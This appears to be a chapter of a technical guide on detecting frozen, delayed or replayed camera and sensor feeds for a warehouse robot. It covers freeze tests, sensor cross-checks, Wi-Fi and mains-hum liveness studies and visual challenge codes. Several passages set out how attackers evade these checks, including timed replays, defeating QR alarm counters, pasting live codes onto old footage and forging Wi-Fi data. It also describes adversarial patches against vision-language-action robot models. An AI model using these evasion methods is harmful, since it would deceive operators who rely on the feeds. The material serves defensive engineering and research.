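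The user can change both the threshold and the duration. The default threshold is an average difference of 0.256 levels on a scale of 256 grey levels. Raw frames with a noise of 2 levels differ by 2.26 levels on average, almost nine times the threshold, so a live raw feed passes easily.

When a camera averages frames, the result of a freeze test can depend on which earlier frame each new frame is compared with. With 16-frame averaging, neighbouring frames differ by only 0.14 levels on average, so a test that compared each frame with the one before it would report a freeze. FFmpeg's filter instead compares each frame with the first frame of the still period. By the fourth frame after that one, the difference has grown to 0.28 levels, and the filter correctly treats the feed as moving.

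The two-second default is too long for the robot, which travels three metres in that time. It would also miss all the Toyota freezes described earlier, which lasted at most 1.8 seconds. The robot's designer might choose 100 milliseconds instead, but this would cause more false alarms whenever the scene is still.

### A counter drawn into the picture

The counters in the previous section are sent alongside the image, so a faulty program can attach a new number to an old picture. A camera can prevent this by drawing the number into the picture, where it stays through the driver, buffer and compression.

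For example, the camera could show the frame number in binary as a row of 16 small squares in one corner, black for 0 and white for 1. The receiver averages the pixels in each square, reads the number and checks that it has gone up by one. Squares of eight by eight pixels should survive ordinary compression. A 16-bit number repeats after about 36 minutes at 30 frames a second, which is long enough to reveal a freeze.

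The receiver can check that the number the camera draws on each frame keeps rising. This works in the dark and in front of a blank wall, but it detects a freeze only if it happens after the camera draws the number. If the light-sensitive part of the sensor sticks while the electronics behind it keep running, the number will keep rising on top of a frozen picture. The receiver should therefore also run a noise test on the rest of the frame.

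Many image sensors can also send a fixed test pattern, such as colour bars, instead of a picture. If the bars arrive when the receiver requests them, the path from the sensor's electronics to the receiver is working. The robot loses a frame each time, and the pattern doesn't test whether the pixels respond to light.

### Checksums in display hardware

Some chips run a freeze test in hardware. Texas Instruments' *End-to-End Functional Safety* (2023) describes two methods of detecting a frozen picture in camera mirrors, which replace a car's mirrors with cameras and screens. A frozen picture could show an empty lane after another car has moved into it. In the first method, the system copies the displayed frame back into memory, computes its checksum and compares it with those of neighbouring frames. In the second, the system sends the frame number and timestamp with the picture over the display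 connection, and the receiving end compares them across several frames.

Texas Instruments also documents a display controller that tests selected regions of the picture. For each frame, the controller computes a checksum of the region, called a signature, and compares it with the previous frame's signature. It counts consecutive matches, and when the count exceeds a limit set by the designer, it sends the processor an interrupt, a signal to run a particular piece of code at once.

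With a limit of three repeats at 30 frames a second, the interrupt comes at the fourth repeat, 133 milliseconds after the last new picture. The warehouse robot would travel 20 centimetres in that time. The controller uses different interrupts for a stalled display pipeline, so the software can tell whether the incoming picture has frozen or the display hardware has failed.

The controller can also compare a region with a reference signature to check that the screen shows the right picture. This would suit a warning icon that always looks the same. But *Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering* (2024) notes that carmakers now use overlay effects, which can turn a red icon orange and make a correct display fail the comparison. An overlay can also make a freeze test miss a frozen reversing picture, because moving guide lines drawn over the picture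 keep changing the signature. The designer should choose a region without overlays or compute the signature before the car adds them.

The robot has no display in its control path, so it needs the check earlier. The patent application *Methods and Apparatus for Image Frame Freeze Detection* (Nandan, 2021) describes a hardware accelerator that computes a checksum from image data while processing it. The best place for the robot's check would be the last processing step before the model, where it would catch a freeze in any earlier step.

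### Stuck readings from simple sensors

A thermometer or pressure gauge sends a single number at a time, and one repeat means little. A receiver can instead test whether a group of recent readings varies as much as it should. For a window of *n* readings, it computes

*variance = sum of (reading − mean)² / (n − 1)*

and reports a stuck sensor if the result is below a chosen minimum.

Suppose the warehouse thermometer reports hundredths of a degree once a second, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees. Ten readings from a steady room might be 21.03, 20.96, 21.08, 20.99, 21.01, 20.94, 21.05, 21.02, 20.97 and 20.95. Their mean is 21.00 and their variance is 0.0021, close to the expected 0.0025. If the reading sticks at 21.00, the variance is zero.

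A minimum variance of 0.00025, one tenth of the expected value, separates these two cases. But a healthy thermometer's variance would fall below it by chance in about one window out of 2,700, or three times a day with a new window every ten seconds. A window of 30 readings reduces the chance of a false alarm to less than one in a billion, but the test then needs about half a minute of stuck readings to detect the fault. That delay is acceptable for a warehouse thermometer, but a sensor that controls the robot's speed would have to take readings much more often.

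The test works only if the sensor reports small enough steps. If the same thermometer rounded to the nearest half degree, it could report 21.0 all day and fail the test even though it was healthy. A stuck element can also pass if the electronics after it add noise. Also setting a maximum variance would catch some faults of this kind, such as a loose wire that picks up interference, but a stuck element with ordinary noise looks just like a working sensor in a steady room.

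### Still scenes and moving clocks

False alarms are most likely when the robot waits in an empty aisle and its camera compresses the video. Running the test on raw frames avoids them. If the robot has only compressed video, the designer can require a long still period before an alarm when the wheels are stopped and a short one when they are turning, because a moving robot should see a changing picture.

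A moving clock creates the opposite problem when a program keeps drawing the time on each picture after the camera feed has frozen. The digits change every second, and so does the hash. Whether the average difference changes enough to hide the freeze depends on the size of the picture. If the digits alter 2,000 pixels by 200 grey levels each, the average difference over a 1920-by-1080 greyscale picture is 0.19 levels. This is below FFmpeg's default threshold, so the filter still detects the freeze. In a 640-by-480 picture, the same digits produce an average of 1.3 levels. The filter then takes a new reference picture every second and never reaches the two seconds it needs to report a freeze.

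An application can hang while the desktop's clock and blinking cursor keep moving, so a software agent that checks for any change on the screen can miss the freeze. The agent can ignore the areas where the clock and cursor appear, or it can divide the picture into tiles, test each one, and report a freeze if most tiles don't change. Requiring every tile to change would cause false alarms, since a live desktop may have large blank areas, and a page that is still loading may not change for several seconds.

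| Feed | Hash of the whole picture | Average difference | Counter drawn by the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, raw, still scene | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Live, compressed, still scene | May cause a false alarm | May cause a false alarm | Passes |
| Last picture repeats | Detects the freeze | Detects the freeze | Detects the freeze |
| Last picture repeats under a moving clock | Misses the freeze | Depends on the size of the clock | Detects the freeze |
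| Sensor's pixels are stuck, but the drawn counter runs | Misses the freeze | Usually detects the freeze | Misses the freeze |

### Frozen images in reversing cameras

A third recall, after the Toyota and Ford recalls described earlier, shows how hard it can be to confirm that a freeze has been repaired. Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-684* (2024) covered 144,516 Maverick pickup trucks. The software in the truck's radio unit, which processes live video from the rear camera, had a memory leak (it failed to release memory it no longer needed). This could freeze the image while the driver was reversing, and the driver would get no warning.

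Ford knew of 4 warranty claims, 7 owner questionnaires sent to NHTSA and 22 other complaints. It also knew of two accidents without injuries. The first report was from April 2022, but NHTSA didn't contact Ford about the problem until June 2024. Ford and its supplier then reproduced the freeze by stress-testing several versions of the software.

In November 2024, Ford enlarged the recall to 273,701 trucks and moved the end of the affected production period from November 2023 to November 2024. Ford had reported in its first filing that it could not reproduce the freeze on the newer software then in production. The larger recall appears to include trucks with that version too, so failing to reproduce the fault was weak evidence that the software was safe.

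The repair was a software update. Ford's *New Vehicle Demonstration / Delivery Hold* (2025) gave dealers instructions for it in March 2025. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V684* (2026) lists 183,599 trucks, about two thirds of the total, as repaired by the first quarter of 2026.

The update may not have fully solved the problem. Sanchez (2026) reports in *Owners Claim Ford Maverick's Camera Issue Wasn't Fixed After Recall* that NHTSA has opened a query into whether the repair worked, following five complaints of frozen images after the repair. The query covers about 273,000 trucks, which does not mean that all of them are still defective. Two owners have also sued Ford, alleging that the repair failed, according to *Ford Maverick Class Action Lawsuit Says Recall Failed*.

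Five complaints are too few to estimate how often the repair fails, especially since drivers can report only the freezes they notice. A checksum test at the radio's video output could have detected frozen pictures without anyone first finding the memory leak. If the radio had also logged each detection, Ford could have counted freezes before and after the update.

The total for all reversing-camera recalls, which covers faults such as blank screens and reversed images as well as freezes, is much larger. Carscoops' *Backup Cameras Have Triggered 21 Million Recalls* cites a Bloomberg analysis of NHTSA data showing that carmakers recalled about 21 million cars in the eight years after the US made the cameras mandatory.

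### Recordings with real noise and motion

If someone plays the robot a recording of yesterday's run down the aisle, the pictures contain real sensor noise. The shelves move past, no two frames are identical, and the average difference between frames is as large as on a live run. Recorded temperatures likewise have the same variance as readings from a working thermometer.

An attacker who replays a short recording has to loop it. When the loop restarts, the first frame returns with exactly the same noise, so the robot can detect the repeat by checking the frame's hash against stored hashes of past frames. This check fails if the attacker recompresses the video on each pass, because the hashes change. A recording longer than the robot's run doesn't need to repeat, and if the robot has never received its frames before, neither the hash store nor the noise tests can distinguish them from live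 ones.

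## Checking a feed against other sensors

A recording that passes the noise and repeat tests still shows the world at an earlier time, so it may disagree with what a second sensor measures now. Comparing the feed with that sensor is a passive check, because the agent uses signals it already receives and changes nothing in the scene.

### Residuals and thresholds

The robot has only one camera, but many robots also carry a gyroscope, a small chip that measures how fast they rotate. The rotation largely determines how far the picture should shift from one frame to the next, so the receiver can test the camera against the gyroscope:

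1. Predict the shift of the picture from the gyroscope's reading.
2. Measure the actual shift and subtract the prediction. The difference is the residual.
3. Accumulate the residuals over several frames, minus an allowance for ordinary error.
4. Fail the check if the total passes a threshold.

The third step is there because a single residual can be large by accident, for instance when motion blurs a frame. A common way to accumulate residuals is the cumulative sum:

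*score = max(0, previous score + |residual| − allowance)*

On a live feed, most residuals are smaller than the allowance, so the score keeps returning to zero. If the picture and the gyroscope disagree for several frames in a row, the score climbs. The designer can choose the allowance by recording live runs and looking at the usual size of the residuals. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to reach.

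### A turn that the picture does not show

Suppose the camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, so one degree near the centre spans about 9.7 pixels. When the robot turns left by one degree, the picture shifts right by about that much, almost regardless of how far away the shelves are. When the robot drives forward, the shelves on the left move left and those on the right move right, so their shifts roughly cancel in the average. The receiver can measure the shift by sliding one frame across the next until they match best.

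The robot now turns a corner at 30 degrees per second, or one degree per frame, while an attacker plays a recording of it driving straight. The allowance is 2 pixels and the threshold is 20.

| Frame | Shift predicted from gyroscope | Shift in live picture | Score if live | Shift in recording | Score if replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| First of the turn | 9.7 | 9.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 7.4 |
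| Second | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 15.6 |
| Third | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 23.1: alarm |

The alarm comes a tenth of a second into the turn, during which the robot travels at most 15 centimetres.

A slow turn is harder to detect. At 3 degrees per second, the predicted shift is only about 1 pixel per frame, which is less than the allowance, so the score may never rise. The receiver can catch it by adding up the shifts over a second, keeping their signs, before comparing them. The predicted total is then 29 pixels. If each frame has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the errors partly cancel and the sum has a standard deviation of only 5.5 pixels. However, the check takes a second, and a small constant error in the gyroscope adds more to the sum the longer the sum runs.

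An attacker could choose a recording of the same turn, but would have to start it at the right moment. A recorded turn that begins two frames early scores about 15 and passes, but one that begins three frames early sets off the alarm. The attacker therefore has to match the robot's turn to within about 67 milliseconds, and do the same at the next corner. This is difficult if someone starts the recording by hand, but easier if the robot drives the same route on a strict schedule.

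The same comparison can measure a delay. The receiver shifts the sequence of picture movements earlier, one frame at a time, to find the shift that best fits the gyroscope's sequence. If the best fit comes at 120 frames, at 30 frames per second, the picture is four seconds late. This method reveals a constant delay, which arrival times cannot show, and it works even if the camera supplies no capture times. It works only if the robot changes direction or speed, because during steady driving every shift fits equally well.

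### Video and Wi-Fi

A camera on the warehouse wall doesn't move, so a gyroscope can't help check its feed. The check needs a second signal from the room, which Wi-Fi can supply. A Wi-Fi receiver measures how the radio signal changes between the transmitter and the receiver in each of many narrow frequency bands. These measurements, called channel state information, vary when someone moves nearby because the human body reflects radio waves.

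*SurFi* (Lakshmanan, Bang and colleagues, 2019) used this to detect looped surveillance video. The system waits for the Wi-Fi measurements, rather than the video, to show that an event has started, because the video may be false. It then extracts three values from each signal: the event's start, its end, and the main frequency of the movement, such as 0.6 hertz for an arm going up and down about once every 1.7 seconds. It tracks movement in the video with OpenPose, a program that locates people's joints in an image.

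The system awards one point each if the signals' start times are within 2.5 seconds of each other, their end times within 2 seconds and their frequencies within 0.25 hertz. In the tests, live video scored between 2.5 and 2.8 points on average and looped video about 0.8. The scores varied widely between events, so the system averages the scores from several events before deciding.

Lakshmanan and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 98.8 percent, meaning the share of looped videos that the system detected, with 0.1 percent false positives after five events. After one event, the system detected 36 percent at the same false positive rate. Each event lasted 10 to 30 seconds, so five take at least 50 seconds. The researchers also assembled the sequences from separate trials, which leaves out any links there might be between successive events in a real room.

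The experiment was small, with four people in an office of 4.9 by 2.6 metres. They performed three scripted movements at 0.6, 1 and 1.6 hertz, and each looped video showed a different movement from the one taking place. Those frequencies are far enough apart for the 0.25-hertz limit to separate them, but two people walking around a shop might be much harder to tell apart. None of the looped videos showed an empty room, which a burglar would probably choose. That mismatch should be easier to detect, though, because the Wi-Fi would register an event while the video showed no movement.

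The receiver's position also matters. When Lakshmanan and colleagues placed it 0.9 metres from a corridor, people walking past outside registered as events in the room, but at 3.6 metres they did not.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) made the comparison much faster in *Forgery Attack Detection in Surveillance Video Streams Using Wi-Fi Channel State Information*. They trained a neural network to estimate from the Wi-Fi measurements where people's joints should appear in the picture. A second network compares this estimate with the joints that OpenPose finds in the video. The system checks each 1.6-second clip with about 0.56 seconds of computing. In tests with up to four people in two offices and a corridor, it detected 99.3 percent of replayed clips and raised false alarms on 1.0 percent of live ones.

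At a one percent false alarm rate, a camera that runs all day would raise 540 false alarms, because it produces 54,000 such clips. If the errors were independent, waiting for three failures in a row would reduce this to about one every 18 days and delay detection by only a few seconds. They probably aren't independent, since whatever causes an error in one clip is likely to still be there in the next. Huang and colleagues also trained and tested the system separately in each room, so a new room may need its own training data.

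Both systems suit a fixed camera. On a moving robot, the robot's own motion would keep changing the radio signal, and the networks would have to separate those changes from the ones people cause by moving.

### The hum of the power grid

Mains electricity alternates at a nominal 50 or 60 cycles a second, but the frequency drifts slightly as demand changes. The drift is almost the same across a whole grid and follows no regular pattern, so mains hum in a recording can help show when it was made.

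Nagothu, Chen and colleagues, in *Detecting Malicious False Frame Injection Attacks on Video Surveillance at the Edge*, compared the electrical hum in a camera's soundtrack with a reference taken directly from a power socket. At their university in New York State, the frequency stayed within about 0.02 hertz of 60, and a drift that small is hard to measure in a few seconds of noisy sound. The hum also contains multiples of the basic frequency, where the drift is proportionally larger. At 300 hertz, where they found a strong signal, a drift of 0.02 hertz becomes 0.1.

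Their program repeatedly estimates the frequency in both signals and computes the correlation between the two sequences of estimates. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. The program treats anything below 0.8 as a possible replay. It allows for a small time shift because the clocks in two recording devices never run at exactly the same speed.

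With only 10 seconds of sound, the correlation sometimes fell below the threshold on live audio, so the researchers concluded that the method needs at least 25 to 30 seconds. The program can then repeat the test every five seconds. When the researchers began a replay 300 seconds into the experiment, the frequency in the soundtrack visibly departed from the reference. They give no detection rate over a large number of attacks, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how often it fails.

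This test checks only the sound, so it would pass a feed in which an attacker had replaced the pictures but left the live sound in place. The hum can also appear in the video, because many mains-powered lamps flicker with the current. Extracting it from video takes more computation and requires such a lamp in view, so Nagothu and colleagues left this for later work.

The method suits the wall camera better than the robot. The robot travels 37.5 metres in 25 seconds, and a moving, battery-powered device picks up extra noise near the frequencies of interest. The hum is useful against an old recording, but it is weak against a live forgery because anyone connected to the same grid can measure it.

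### A robot arm in the picture

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and written instructions into movement. Many control an arm that the camera can see, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's position without using the camera. These measurements of the robot's own body are called proprioception.

Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, compare the two. From the joint readings, the shape of the arm and the camera's known position, their program calculates which cells of the picture the arm's wrist and gripper should occupy. It then examines the features that the model itself extracts from each cell and estimates how much they resemble the robot, compared with the background. Finally, it computes

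*score = √(sum over all cells of weight × distance²)*

where the weight is the cell's share of the total resemblance and the distance runs from that cell to the nearest one where the arm should be. If everything that looks like the robot is in the expected place, the score is close to zero.

They built this to detect adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that mislead a vision model. Some patches make the model respond as if there were a second robot arm in the picture. With a threshold chosen without any attack data, the check detected on average 97.8 percent of attacked frames for the model OpenVLA and 93.8 percent for π0, with false-alarm rates of 1.7 and 0.9 percent. The researchers also tried it on a real arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence on, which also suppresses the suspicious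 part of the picture, the patch was detected in all 20 attempts and the arm succeeded in 16.

None of these experiments involved an old picture. Wang and colleagues write in an appendix that the method could be extended to detect camera delay or a camera knocked out of position, but they tested only the second. They rotated the simulated camera's view by 3 to 9 degrees without updating its recorded position. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen frame from the rotated camera scored higher than a randomly chosen normal frame (guessing would give 0.5). This was 0.85 to 0.88 at 3 degrees and 0.94 to 0.98 for larger rotations.

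A late picture of a moving arm should cause a similar mismatch. If the arm moves at half a metre per second and the picture is 200 milliseconds late, the arm appears 10 centimetres behind its true position. Detection depends on how many cells those 10 centimetres cover, since a shift within a single cell hardly changes the score. When the arm stops, the mismatch disappears even though the picture is still late. The idea is promising as a liveness check, but it needs its own tests with delayed, frozen and replayed video.

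### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

Comparing sensors is much less useful if the same fault can affect several of them. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 on a check flight crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010) gives the conclusions of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

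The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A320's computers normally use these sensors to keep the aircraft from stalling. According to the BEA, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving while the aircraft was flying level at about 32,000 feet.

Ice had blocked both sensors. A Flight Safety Foundation account of the investigation explains that workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors. Water got into at least two of them and froze during the flight. The crew didn't know. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a later paper on the investigation, describes how they lost control during low-speed checks at a relatively low altitude, while demonstrating the protection against high angles of attack. The accident summary *A320, vicinity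 Perpignan France, 2008* reports that the two blocked sensors had made that protection inoperative. The crew kept slowing down, and the protection did not activate when they would have expected it to.

A system with three sensors often compares them by majority, keeping the two readings that agree and rejecting the third. This works well if one sensor sticks, but it can fail if two do. Sensors that stick during steady flight are likely to stick at similar values, because the true angle is barely changing. Suppose two stick at 4 degrees and the aircraft then slows until the true angle is 12. A majority comparison would reject the 12-degree reading, which is the only correct one. Testing each sensor's variance separately, as with the warehouse thermometer, might catch the fault, because each test doesn't depend on the other two sensors.

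A shared cause can make sensors fail together much more often. For example, with invented numbers, if each of the three sensors sticks on one flight in 1,000 and the failures are independent, at least two stick together on about 3 flights in a million. If careless washing also blocks two sensors on one flight in 10,000, that happens on 100 flights in a million, more than 30 times as often. Halving each sensor's failure rate would barely change the total, but protecting the sensors during washing, or using a different type of sensor that water doesn't affect, would reduce it greatly.

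Agreement between sensors is therefore evidence that a feed is live only to the extent that the sensors can fail independently. For the warehouse robot, this also depends on the buffers and programs that handle the sensors' data. If the camera and the gyroscope send their data through the same overfull buffer, both streams can arrive equally late. The shift in the picture will then match the shift calculated from the gyroscope's reading, and the residual will stay near zero. If one program reads both sensors and hangs during a straight run, it may keep repeating an unchanged picture and a rotation of zero, which also agree.

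The designer can look for such links by listing everything the two signals share, including power supplies, cables, programs, clocks and cleaning procedures. It helps to run the gyroscope's data through a separate program with its own timestamps. The agent can also compare the picture with its steering commands, since it knows when it sent them. A later section describes adding small random changes to those commands for this purpose.

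When two sensors disagree, the robot can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. If the camera picture stays still while the gyroscope indicates a turn, the picture may be a recording or the gyroscope may be broken. The robot shouldn't steer by the camera until it has more evidence.

### Idle scenes and forged agreement

When the robot waits in an empty aisle, the gyroscope readings imply no image shift and the camera shows none, so a live feed, a frozen picture and yesterday's recording of the same aisle all produce a residual of zero. The same problem occurs with the wall camera at night, when nobody is moving and SurFi has no event to compare. A score of zero can mean that the signals agreed during an event or that there was nothing to compare, and the program should record these as different results.

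The robot can store the time of the last informative comparison, such as the last time it turned and the picture matched the gyroscope, and treat that evidence as stale after a few seconds. If it has been standing still for ten minutes, it has no recent evidence from this check that the aisle ahead is still clear, even if the check's score is low.

The comparison also assumes that an attacker controls only one of the signals. Someone who can write to both the camera and gyroscope feeds can replay recordings from the same run, and they will still match. Shen and colleagues' attack on a robot arm, described earlier, forged the joint readings that a check like Wang and colleagues' relies on. Authenticating the second signal with its own key, on separate hardware, forces an attacker to break into two systems instead of one.

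Both research teams assumed that nobody could forge the Wi-Fi measurements. *Phantom-CSI Attacks against Wireless Liveness Detection* (He and Fang, 2023) tested that assumption by forging measurements to match the fake video. A Wi-Fi check that had detected 100 percent of spoofed videos then detected 4.4 percent.

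## Visual challenges placed in front of the camera

Comparing a camera with a second sensor produces no evidence while the scene is still. Instead of waiting for something to happen, a verifier (the program that checks the feed) can make an unpredictable change in front of the camera, called a challenge, and look for that change in the incoming images. This works like the digital nonces described earlier, except that the random value reaches the camera as light, so the camera needs no key or special software.

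In the warehouse, a screen on the wall at the end of an aisle could show the challenges:

1. The verifier picks a random value, records it with the time, and sends it to the screen.
2. The robot's camera photographs the aisle, including the screen.
3. The verifier reads the value in the arriving picture and compares it with the one it chose.
4. It picks a new value and starts again.

If the values match, the camera captured the screen after the verifier chose the value, but the match doesn't directly prove anything about the rest of the picture.

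### How unpredictable a challenge has to be

The simplest challenge is a lamp that the verifier sets to on or off at random. Each setting carries one bit, because the two states are equally likely. One bit per setting is enough to catch someone who plays yesterday's recording straight through, because the recording would match 20 settings in a row only about once in a million tries.

The lamp check fails against an attacker who controls the camera and can watch the lamp. Valente and Cárdenas pointed out in *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras* (2015) that this attacker needs only two saved pictures, one with the lamp on and one with it off, and can send whichever matches the lamp's current state. Switching the lamp more often doesn't help, since the same two pictures work for every challenge.

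They proposed showing random strings of letters and digits instead. With 26 capital letters, 26 small letters and 10 digits, each character has 62 possible values, so a string of 50 characters contains

*50 × log₂(62) ≈ 298 bits*

There are about 4 × 10⁸⁹ such strings. If the screen shows a new one every three seconds, an attacker who records it for a year collects about 10.5 million. The chance that the next string is among them is less than one in 10⁸².

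A much shorter string would be enough. Four characters are too few, because they allow only 14.8 million combinations, and a year's recording would contain the next string displayed about half the time. With ten characters, or 60 bits, the chance falls to about one in 80 billion. More characters than that add little protection, because an attacker who can't reuse an old string will copy the current one.

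A short string also helps the robot read the screen from farther away. A QR code can hold ten characters in a grid of 21 by 21 squares, while 50 characters need about 29 by 29. If the QR reader needs three camera pixels per square, a robot with the camera from the gyroscope example could read a one-metre-wide code from nearly 9 metres with ten characters, and from about 6 metres with 50.

### How often the challenge has to change

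An attacker can also record a picture just after a new code appears and repeat it for as long as the verifier accepts that code. The verifier has to accept a code for a little while after replacing it, because pictures take time to arrive. The oldest picture that can pass therefore has this age:

*maximum age = time between challenges + allowed delay*

With a new code every three seconds and an allowed delay of one second, a picture can be four seconds old, and the robot travels six metres in that time. With an allowed delay of 60 milliseconds, the screen would have to change every 40 milliseconds to stay within the robot's limit of 100. That is barely longer than the gap between camera frames, so many pictures would catch the screen in the middle of a change. For steering, the robot is better off using the screen as an occasional confirmation and relying on timestamps and counters in between.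 A camera that guards a door can tolerate longer gaps.

### The 2015 experiments

Valente and Cárdenas designed their system for fixed security cameras. In one of their examples, cameras that monitored access to a lottery's number-generating computers recorded only one second per minute, and prosecutors argued that the defendant had tampered with the equipment. Someone who has taken over a camera may also have its secret keys, so they put the check outside the camera. Their design adds only a screen and a verifier to an existing installation, and the verifier is the part that has to be trustworthy. If the verifier also securely stores past challenges and their times, an investigator can later test whether someone has altered the archived footage.

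A test of the idea used a wireless security camera pointed at a screen. For each of six string lengths, the screen showed 100 random challenges, both as plain text and as QR codes. One program recognised the text and another decoded the codes.

The two formats fail in different ways. A QR code contains extra data for correcting errors, so the reader either recovers the whole string or reports that it can't decode the code. Text recognition usually returns something close to the right string, so the researchers measured

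*accuracy = (length − edits) / length*

where *edits* is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn the result into the correct string.

Reading the camera's raw picture was often unreliable, so the researchers made two copies of each picture in pure black and white, using slightly different brightness thresholds, and ran the reader on all three versions. For QR codes, one readable version was enough. In one picture, the code was readable at a threshold of 70, but not at 75 or in the raw picture.

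| Characters in the string | QR codes decoded, raw picture | QR codes decoded, with extra copies | Text accuracy, raw picture | Text accuracy, with extra copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% | 99% | 86% | 89% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 83% | 93% |
| 150 | 94% | 97% | 86% | 89% |
| 200 | 90% | 100% | 84% | 89% |
| 250 | 70% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| 300 | 76% | 94% | 89% | 93% |

The screen and the camera caused most of these errors. Given the original digital images, the programs decoded all 600 QR codes and read the text with more than 98 percent accuracy.

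### When to raise an alarm

Since a live feed sometimes produces an unreadable code, the verifier can't raise an alarm at every failure. For QR codes, Valente and Cárdenas used a count:

- If the code decodes to the wrong string, the verifier raises an alarm at once, because this never happened on a live feed.
- If the code is unreadable, the count goes up by one.
- If the code is correct, the count goes down by one, but not below zero.
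- At the fourth unreadable code in a row, the verifier raises an alarm.

In their tests without an attack, no more than two codes in a row were unreadable.

For text, they used the cumulative sum from the comparison between camera and gyroscope:

*S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + ε_k − δ)*

Here *S_k* is the score after challenge *k*, and the error *ε_k* replaces the residual. They set the allowance *δ* to 8 and the alarm threshold to 15. These values suit their 100-character strings, which the program read with about seven errors on average.

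In the example below, the first four errors are invented values typical of a live feed. The fifth is the error measured in a replay of old footage.

| Challenge | Error | Error − 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| 5 (old footage) | 96 | 88 | 90: alarm |

Both rules caught old footage at the first challenge. An old QR code still decodes, but to the wrong string. Old text matches the current string in only a few characters, by chance, so a single replayed picture takes the score far past the threshold.

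Neither rule caused a false alarm in the tests, but 100 challenges per length are too few to predict how often false alarms would occur over months. With a new code every three seconds, the verifier checks 28,800 codes a day. If one percent are unreadable and the failures are independent, four in a row occur about once in ten years. At ten percent, the rate measured for 250 characters, the verifier would raise about three false alarms a day. Real failures probably come in groups, because glare on the screen or a person standing in front of it affects several codes in a row.

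### An attacker who knows the alarm rule

An attacker who knows about this tolerance of unreadable QR codes can exploit it. The attacker blurs or covers the code in three pictures in a row, stops before the fourth, and sends three good pictures to reset the count. Valente and Cárdenas estimate that with a new code every three seconds, activity in front of the camera can go unseen for about nine seconds. The warehouse robot would travel 13.5 metres in that time.

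They estimate that changing the code every second and raising the alarm at the third failure would reduce this to two seconds. But if one percent of codes were unreadable and failures were independent, false alarms would occur about once every 12 days instead of once in ten years.

The text rule doesn't have this weakness. Covering the text produces an error of nearly 100, so even one covered string triggers the alarm. Measured accuracy was lower for text than for most of the QR codes, but text gave the attacker less opportunity to avoid detection because the verifier could distinguish a slightly misread string from a missing one.

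A second count of failures over a longer period could improve the QR rule, though the researchers did not test this. An attacker who alternates three unreadable codes with three readable ones causes nine to eleven failures in a minute with 20 codes. If three percent of codes normally fail, six or more failures occur by chance in only about one in 50,000 such minutes, so an alarm at six would expose the pattern within a minute.

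### Pasting the current code onto old footage

An attacker who controls the camera can cut the code out of the live picture and paste it onto a recording of the empty room from the day before, or intercept the code on its way to the screen and draw it onto the recording. The verifier then reads the correct string at the correct time, although the rest of the picture is a day old. This remained the hard case because neither a longer string nor a stricter alarm rule stops it.

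A random value shown on a screen in the camera's view proves only that the small area showing the screen is current. Like a signature that covers a frame's counter but not its pixels, it leaves the rest of the picture unverified, so the verifier must still check whether the rest was captured at the same time.

Valente and Cárdenas tried a method from image forensics called error level analysis. JPEG compression discards some detail each time a picture is saved. An area with a different save history from the rest of the picture tends to change by a different amount when the picture is saved again. In their forged picture, the pasted code stood out clearly. However, they showed only one genuine and one forged picture and had no automatic test, so they have no detection rate for this attack. They also expected a contest between forensic tools and programs that hide the traces.

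A follow-up article, *Improving the security of visual challenges* (2019), addresses attackers who capture the correct challenge and re-create it in a false picture. It adds algorithms to detect these attackers and new challenges that make the forgery harder to hide. A challenge can now come from infrared LEDs or coloured light bulbs as well as a display.

Coloured light helps because it falls on the whole scene. If a bulb in the aisle turns from white to blue, the shelves, the floor and any forklift should all change colour, each according to its own surface. Pasting just the blue bulb into an old picture leaves everything around it in the wrong light. Infrared light can do much the same without disturbing people, provided the camera is sensitive to it.

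A forger can still prepare for this if the camera and lamps are fixed, because in raw brightness values, a picture lit by two lamps equals the sum of the pictures lit by each one alone, minus any background light counted twice. Ten lamps can form 1,024 on-off patterns, but forging them is easier than that number suggests, because someone with 11 pictures of the empty room, one for each lamp and one with all of them off, can calculate the rest.

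A lamp on the moving robot is harder to imitate. Its light weakens with the square of the distance, so a forklift 3 metres ahead receives 16 times as much as a wall 12 metres ahead. A forger would have to brighten everything in view according to its distance from the robot's current position, rather than brighten the whole picture evenly. But the lamp's effect may be too weak to measure at the far end of a bright aisle.

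### Light reflected from a face

During a video call, light from a person's screen falls on their face. A verifier can show a random series of colours on the screen and check whether the same changes appear on the skin in the returned video soon afterwards. The changes should also follow the shape of a face, since the nose and cheeks catch the light at different angles, whereas a flat photograph changes more evenly.

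Flashing colours interrupt a meeting and alert a forger to the check. Choi (2024), in *Building Secure and Engaging Video Communication by Using Monitor Illumination*, avoided both problems by using whatever the other person was already sharing, such as lecture slides. The method trains a separate model for each participant, which Choi argues is easier and raises fewer privacy concerns than collecting data from hundreds of people.

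Choi tested it on only four people, with skin types I to IV. The usual medical scale goes up to type VI, the darkest. Darker skin reflects less light, so the results may not hold for everyone. Ordinary slides are also less predictable evidence than a chosen pattern. If one white slide stays up for five minutes, the light on the face barely changes and the verifier has little to compare.

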